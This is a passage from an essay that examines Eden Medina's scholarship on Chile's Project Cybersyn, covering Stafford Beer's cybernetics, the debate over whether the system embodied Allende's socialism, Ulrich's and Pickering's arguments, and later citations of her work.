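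Beer's remark makes the assumption hard to deny. Its effect is less clear, because nobody governed from the room and women could press the buttons as well as men. A lathe operator would have found a room without a keyboard easier to use. But somebody still had to type the figures into the telex machines, and the plans for workers' control gave typists no say over what happened to those figures.

Later writers on the left have drawn opposite lessons from this record. Radical Philosophy's *Transitional programme*, a review of Medina's book, treats Cybersyn as the means by which Chile was to reach a workers' democracy. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls it "a masterful branding effort" and begins with the 1971 strike at the Yarur mill, where workers forced the government to change course without any network. Branding was certainly part of the project. Beer spoke of "the people's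 science", kept his British colleagues out of his public speeches and had the folksinger Ángel Parra write a song about a computer for the factory floor. The label doesn't fairly describe the telex network and the daily reports, but *Jacobin* is more convincing on workers' power, because the review describes what Beer hoped for rather than what happened.

### "The Way of Regulation"

On 27 April 1973, eight days after Kohn's letter, Beer finished a paper called "On Decybernation", which still described the invention as an instrument of revolution. Beer wrote that "The Way of Production", his phrase for the Marxist concern with production, remained necessary, but that "The Way of Regulation" was "an extra requirement of a complex world" that Marx and Lenin had not known.

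Medina doubts that the world had become more complex in the relevant way or that Marx had overlooked something. She thinks it more plausible that Beer's experience building tools for regulation led him to see regulation as part of what a revolution requires. Her explanation fits the months after the strike, when the government was pushing aside its plans for structural change in order to survive. But she calls the emphasis "newfound", and regulation had been Beer's subject since the 1950s. He had only newly placed it beside production in a theory of revolution. He could have been right to do so whatever his reasons, since a government that takes over hundreds of firms has to coordinate them.

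Medina concludes that Cybersyn was neither a success nor a complete failure. Its similarity to Allende's socialism did not make it work, and it struggled even with daily operations as 1973 went on. But it gave the government recent figures and a way to respond to the strike. She suggests that with less skilful management, that crisis or another could have brought Allende down sooner, though she admits that the size of Cybersyn's contribution is debatable. She also argues that nobody can know what the finished system would have done for the revolution, because the coup cut the work short. More time would have allowed the training programmes to begin and more factories to join, but it would not by itself have given Kohn's managers a reason to share their power.

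## Political aims in a technical system, and the article's later use

In the 2006 article, Medina writes that the team designed Cybersyn as an "instrumental embodiment" of Chilean socialism, meaning that political choices shaped the system itself as well as the speeches about it. Beer, the scientific director, and Flores, the political director, led the project jointly, though Beer often strayed into politics. He thought that combining Marxist language with the language of modernisation would make a "powerful political instrument" for winning outside support.

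Medina's evidence comes mainly from the plans for workers' participation and from Schwember's later drawing of a worker in both System 1 and System 5. She reads the drawing as an answer to Marx's complaint that capitalism exhausts workers' bodies and debases their minds. The team often discussed this idea of alienated labour, and Beer told her he considered it one of Marx's most influential ideas. But she also quotes Schwember's remark that any scheme of participation depends strongly on "prevailing ideology", and she argues that Marxism supplied the authority Cybersyn needed to keep working. If so, the design could not secure participation without people around it who already wanted it.

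### A neutral language

Medina denies that cybernetics is a Marxist science or that Cybersyn was an inherently Marxist technology. Beer regarded cybernetics as a way of discovering natural laws and a language for discussing organisation "objectively, without heat". He wrote that cybernetics "should not develop its own ideology; but it should attest to one". He accepted that the same methods could make capitalists richer or strengthen a fascist government. In Medina's summary, Beer thought that cybernetics made Marxism in Chile more efficient and that Marxism gave cybernetics a purpose.

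Medina's claim and Beer's are compatible. A cooperative and a landlord can follow the same accounting rules, but the cooperative makes a political decision if it opens its books to every member. Similarly, cybernetics could be neutral while Cybersyn was socialist, provided that the socialism lay in who received the information and who could act on it. The claim that Cybersyn embodied socialism then depends on whether those arrangements existed in practice.

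The choice of what to measure is a weak point in Beer's neutrality. Thomas, who defends Beer, acknowledges that only an observer can define the criteria for identifying a system and its relevant states. Cyberstride would have produced the same results for a socialist as for a banker, but people with particular concerns had decided what it should count.

Some of Beer's circle came to doubt that cybernetics was objective. In the epilogue of *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina recounts that Beer's friend Heinz von Foerster disputed that cybernetic models represent the world independently of an observer. In autumn 1973 von Foerster began teaching a course at the University of Illinois on the "cybernetics of cybernetics", which treated the observer as part of what was being studied. Flores later adopted this approach, and with the computer scientist Terry Winograd he wrote a book that opens by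 rejecting the assumption of an objective external world. A criticism of Beer does not need to go that far, since someone can believe in an objective world and still see that picking five variables for a textile mill is a decision about what matters there.

### Tools without the politics

In his April 1973 paper "On Decybernation", Beer also warned against adopting Cybersyn piecemeal. The result would be "an old system of government with some new tools", and if people dismantled the invention, the tools "could become instruments of oppression".

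Others had already begun to separate the tools from the politics. Medina reports that members of Chile's opposition parties wrote to congratulate Beer on the design, except for its emphasis on workers' participation. General Carlos Prats, the head of the armed forces, was interested in military uses for the operations room. Andrew Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), a history of British cybernetics, quotes Beer's recollection that further messages from the opposition in July 1973 suggested Allende's successor would continue the project without the "nonsense" about workers. Beer found these messages obnoxious.

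The opposition's interest in the system is a problem for the claim that it embodied Allende's socialism. They disliked that socialism and thought they could remove it while keeping the parts of the system they wanted. They were probably right about the telex network and the software, which would have needed little change.

On 1 March 1973, Beer telexed Espejo that accusations were coming from Britain and the United States, and invitations from Brazil and South Africa. Brazil was then a military dictatorship, and South Africa was under apartheid. "You can see what a false position I am in," Beer added.

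Medina writes in the article that the two governments sent the invitations throughout 1973. She cites only this telex, which Beer sent at the beginning of March. The passage quoted in her book names the countries but not who sent the invitations, and she added the explanation "to build comparable systems" in square brackets. People in both countries were evidently interested in Beer's work, but the telex alone doesn't establish how official that interest was.

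The invitations were a problem for Beer's theory as well as his reputation. If cybernetics should attest to an ideology without having one, it could attest to a Brazilian general's ideology. Beer's objection had to come from his own politics, because no law of cybernetics supported it. He took a decent moral position in his reply to Grosch's attack on Cybersyn in *New Scientist*, saying he would rather put computers at the service of the people than use them to plan nuclear "over-kill" or investigate citizens' credit.

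Beer's warning also relied on his assumption that the complete system would protect people from oppression, but nobody ever ran the complete system. By April 1973 the government regularly used the telex network and the daily reports, neither of which required workers to participate. The factory operations rooms remained a plan, and the recovery times did not keep warnings from CORFO. Chile therefore already had what could fairly be described as the "old system of government with some new tools", under a president Beer admired.

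There is no evidence that Allende's government used these tools to oppress anyone. Pickering does say that during the October strike the network was used for surveillance and central command, with no bargaining between levels. This is a little one-sided, since enterprises also used it to ask one another for fuel and lorries, but the emergency did make the network's central uses the important ones.

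The officers who took power in September 1973 could have used the system in the way Beer feared, but they soon lost interest in it. Their regime became one of the most repressive in Latin America without using it.

### Ulrich's critique and the replies

The systems theorist Werner Ulrich published the most developed attack on the Chilean project, "A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason", in 1981. According to Thomas, Ulrich borrowed Kant's distinction between theoretical reason, which explains what is, and practical reason, which guides decisions about what ought to be. He thought the viable system model offered only theoretical reason, and people designing a society needed both.

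Ulrich separated "intrinsic control" from "intrinsic motivation". A system has intrinsic control if it can stay stable through disturbances without an outside controller, and intrinsic motivation if its members choose its purposes and take responsibility for them. For example, a mill that returned on its own to weaving 1,000 metres of cloth a day after a breakdown would have intrinsic control. If its workers could decide to weave less and run a school in the afternoons, it would also have intrinsic motivation. Ulrich found that Beer's model provided for intrinsic control but took its purposes from outside.

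Ulrich argued that the purpose built into Cybersyn was efficient production, and that the system helped workers only to become "better tools of industrial production". He granted that the government's larger aim was democratic socialism, but called the tool closer to "managerial fascism". That label is absurd, because Cybersyn's staff could not force factory managers to send in their figures. Ulrich's argument holds without it, and directly contradicts Medina's claim by locating the socialism in the government's intentions rather than in the tool, which had an ordinary managerial goal.

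Ulrich also objected to the automatic warnings. As Pickering explains the objection, a human manager learns which problems to pass upward and which to keep quiet about, and so can shield the people below from a vindictive superior. A program that reports every fault when the time runs out cannot protect them in this way. The objection is good, and Pickering does not know whether Beer ever answered it.

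Thomas raises Chilean poverty partly in reply to Ulrich, whose discussion of workers as "tools" gives that poverty too little weight. But workers who need more cloth can also want a say in how the mill produces it.

Thomas also replies that the model is value-free, because science deals with regularities in nature, whereas people make and enforce moral and legal rules. If Beer discovered real laws of viability, nobody can blame the model for what a government does with it. But Thomas admits that it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the model when applied to a social organisation, because any organisation that survives does so under so many particular conditions. This weakens the comparison with natural laws. His reply also creates a problem for Medina's argument, because if the model can't be blamed for tyranny, it can't be credited with socialism either. Even if the model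 is value-free, Ulrich's complaint about the system designed for Chile would remain.

Pickering offers a better defence, based on how the levels of the model were supposed to interact. Beer took the idea from Ashby's homeostat, a machine whose connected units kept changing their settings until all of them were stable. Any unit could upset an arrangement in which the others were stable. In an organisation, a plant and its superiors would likewise each reject the other's proposals until they found one that both could accept. Pickering argues that the critics overlooked this and mistook the model for a chain of command.

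He also concedes to them that managers could easily "switch off" the mutual adjustment and give orders, that the higher levels had the advantage in setting new goals, and that nobody had asked Chilean workers what kind of arrangement they wanted. In response, he points to Cyberfolk, the plan for meters on which the public could register approval or displeasure. Beer's son Simon built ten meters and took them to Chile, where fifteen friends tried them at a lecture. They soon learned to rig the readings and conspired to confuse the lecturer by switching between approval and disapproval. Beer decided that the design needed more research.

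Pickering's defence is convincing for the theory in Beer's books but weaker for Cybersyn. Bargaining between levels requires managers and workers to be able to refuse a proposal through the system, and the team never built a way for them to do so. Patrick Rivett's question "Who controls the controller?" had summed up this difficulty in 1977.

### From the article to the 2011 book

Medina kept the article's central comparison when she expanded her research into *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*. The book repeats, almost word for word, the passage on individual autonomy and the welfare of the collective, including the statement that the tension in Beer's model "mirrors" the one in Allende's socialism. The surrounding text makes the book more cautious than the article about what a design can do.

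Medina gives a much fuller account of Beer's idea of control. Beer distinguished simple systems, such as a window catch, from "exceedingly complex" ones that nobody can describe in detail, such as a brain, a company or a national economy. He proposed treating parts of a complex system as black boxes, where a regulator watches what goes in and what comes out without needing to know what happens inside. This helps explain why he saw no contradiction between regulating a factory and leaving its managers alone.

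The book also describes the Liberty Machine, Beer's earlier design for a government organised as a network, in which people would act on the basis of information rather than official rank. Beer wanted "competent information" to be "free to act". Medina objects that he never examined what made information competent or how experts would settle their disagreements. She adds that he did not clearly distinguish bureaucracy from the checks and balances that slow a government down but prevent abuse. Her objection also applies to his hope that a neutral language would make politics less heated, since people can share a language and still disagree about which facts matter.

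Doubts from inside the project are also more prominent in the book, which includes Espejo's telexes about the problem of power. The article omits the telexes and relies mainly on outside critics and Kohn's letter.

The book adds to the case that politics shaped the design. Medina compares Beer with Harry Braverman, whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) described computers as a means for owners to take skill and control away from workers. Cybersyn did not automate labour, which Medina explains would have made no political sense for a government committed to raising employment. Beer's proposals for workers to control the technology were closer to participatory design, a movement that grew out of Scandinavian trade unions' efforts in the 1970s to give workers influence over the machines they used.

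The contrast with Beer's earlier work supports Medina. According to Pickering, Beer described a factory at a 1960 symposium in Illinois with an artificial brain that would adapt to its market without human intervention. In Chile, he designed a system that sent its warnings to people. Poverty may explain part of the difference, since Chile could hardly have automated its industry with the one mainframe available.

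Medina's book departs furthest from the article in its conclusion about values. In 2006 she noticed that observers separated the technology from its ideology, but she treated this largely as their failure to accept the system as a whole, whereas in 2011 she treats it as a weakness of the design. Beer had placed many of his political safeguards in social and organisational arrangements that other people could easily change. Without those arrangements, she writes, the technology "could support many different forms of government, including totalitarianism".

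Medina borrows part of the explanation from Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science, who observed that inventors need other people to take up their work but lose control of it once others adopt it. The risk is greatest when a system, like Cybersyn, is new and politically disputed, and when using it properly requires people to change their habits. She concludes that designers who try to build particular values into a system have no guarantee that people will use it as intended, or at all.

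I find no reason to dispute this for Cybersyn, but some safeguards are harder to remove than others.

Pickering reports that Beer ideally wanted every plant to have its own computer to process whatever its managers needed. Ordinary figures could then have stayed in the factory, and a minister who wanted them would have had to ask. Chile could not afford the machines, so all the figures went to Santiago, where only custom and a few lines of code kept the government from seeing them. A richer country could have built more of Beer's political aims into the equipment.

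### Later uses of the article and the book

Historians of computing took up the article early. Slava Gerovitch cited it in a 2008 article on why the Soviet Union never built a nationwide computer network. Medina had named his history of Soviet cybernetics as a notable exception to the field's neglect of countries outside the West. She developed the comparison between the Soviet and Chilean systems in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*. She argues that Soviet planners wanted large amounts of production data for central control, whereas Cybersyn sent limited information upward and left factories to manage themselves as far as possible. Chile's smaller economy also made the task easier.

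Mar Hicks cited the article in 2010 in a study of women operators in British computing and advertising, which relates to Medina's point about the missing keyboard. Espejo, the project's former director, cited this account of his own work in a 2009 paper on performance management and regulation. Other citations come from research on building values into mobile technology and on applying the viable system model to a sugarcane supply chain. The authorised Spanish translation appeared in an Argentine journal in 2014.

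Pickering uses the article for a biographical detail, Beer's description of himself as "an old-fashioned Leftist". For the project itself he relies mostly on Beer, which affects his figures. He repeats Beer's statement that by November 1972 about seventy per cent of the "socio-industrial economy", or some four hundred enterprises, was operating within the system. Medina cites Allende's message to Congress six months later, in which he put the share at 26.7 per cent of nationalised industries. Beer may have counted every firm that the telex network reached, including those without a working model in Cyberstride. Allende's lower figure is safer for the system as a whole, since he had no obvious reason to understate it to Congress.

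Medina herself returned to Cybersyn in 2015 to discuss algorithmic regulation, in which computers apply rules to incoming data in order to govern behaviour.

Recent writing on economic planning tends to draw on the book. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) cites it for the project's technical ambition and its political, organisational and material limits. He values Cybersyn as an example of planning through feedback that combined human decisions with selective warnings, but says it did not prove that anyone could centrally optimise a national economy. Medina's evidence supports that reading, since CHECO never got beyond experiments and Cyberstride was built to find exceptions.

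Fernández Salguero's own subject is a computer simulation that compares a central planner with two kinds of market. The planner did better in all fifteen of the main simulated economies, with an average loss of about 0.10 in the first ten, against 0.31 and 0.27 for the markets. He warns against taking this as evidence for planning. Among other advantages, the program sets the planner's rights violations to zero, whatever the planner does. Beer at least had to propose an arrangement that might protect a factory's freedom, whereas the simulation assumes that its planner respects rights.

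*Hidden Histories of Technology and Cybernetics in Latin America*, an essay in Umbau, from the design school in Karlsruhe, praises the research on Cybersyn but argues that the project's "fetishisation" has obscured a much richer history of cybernetics in the region. It also compares Latin America's pioneers with DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that matched well-known American systems at a fraction of the cost. The comparison fits Medina's argument that scarcity can encourage invention, although Cybersyn's team never had to show that its system performed as well as a more expensive one. The complaint about neglect is harder to answer. Medina wrote the article partly to bring Latin America into the history of cybernetics, but readers who go no further than the photographs of Cybersyn's seven white chairs learn about only one project in one country.
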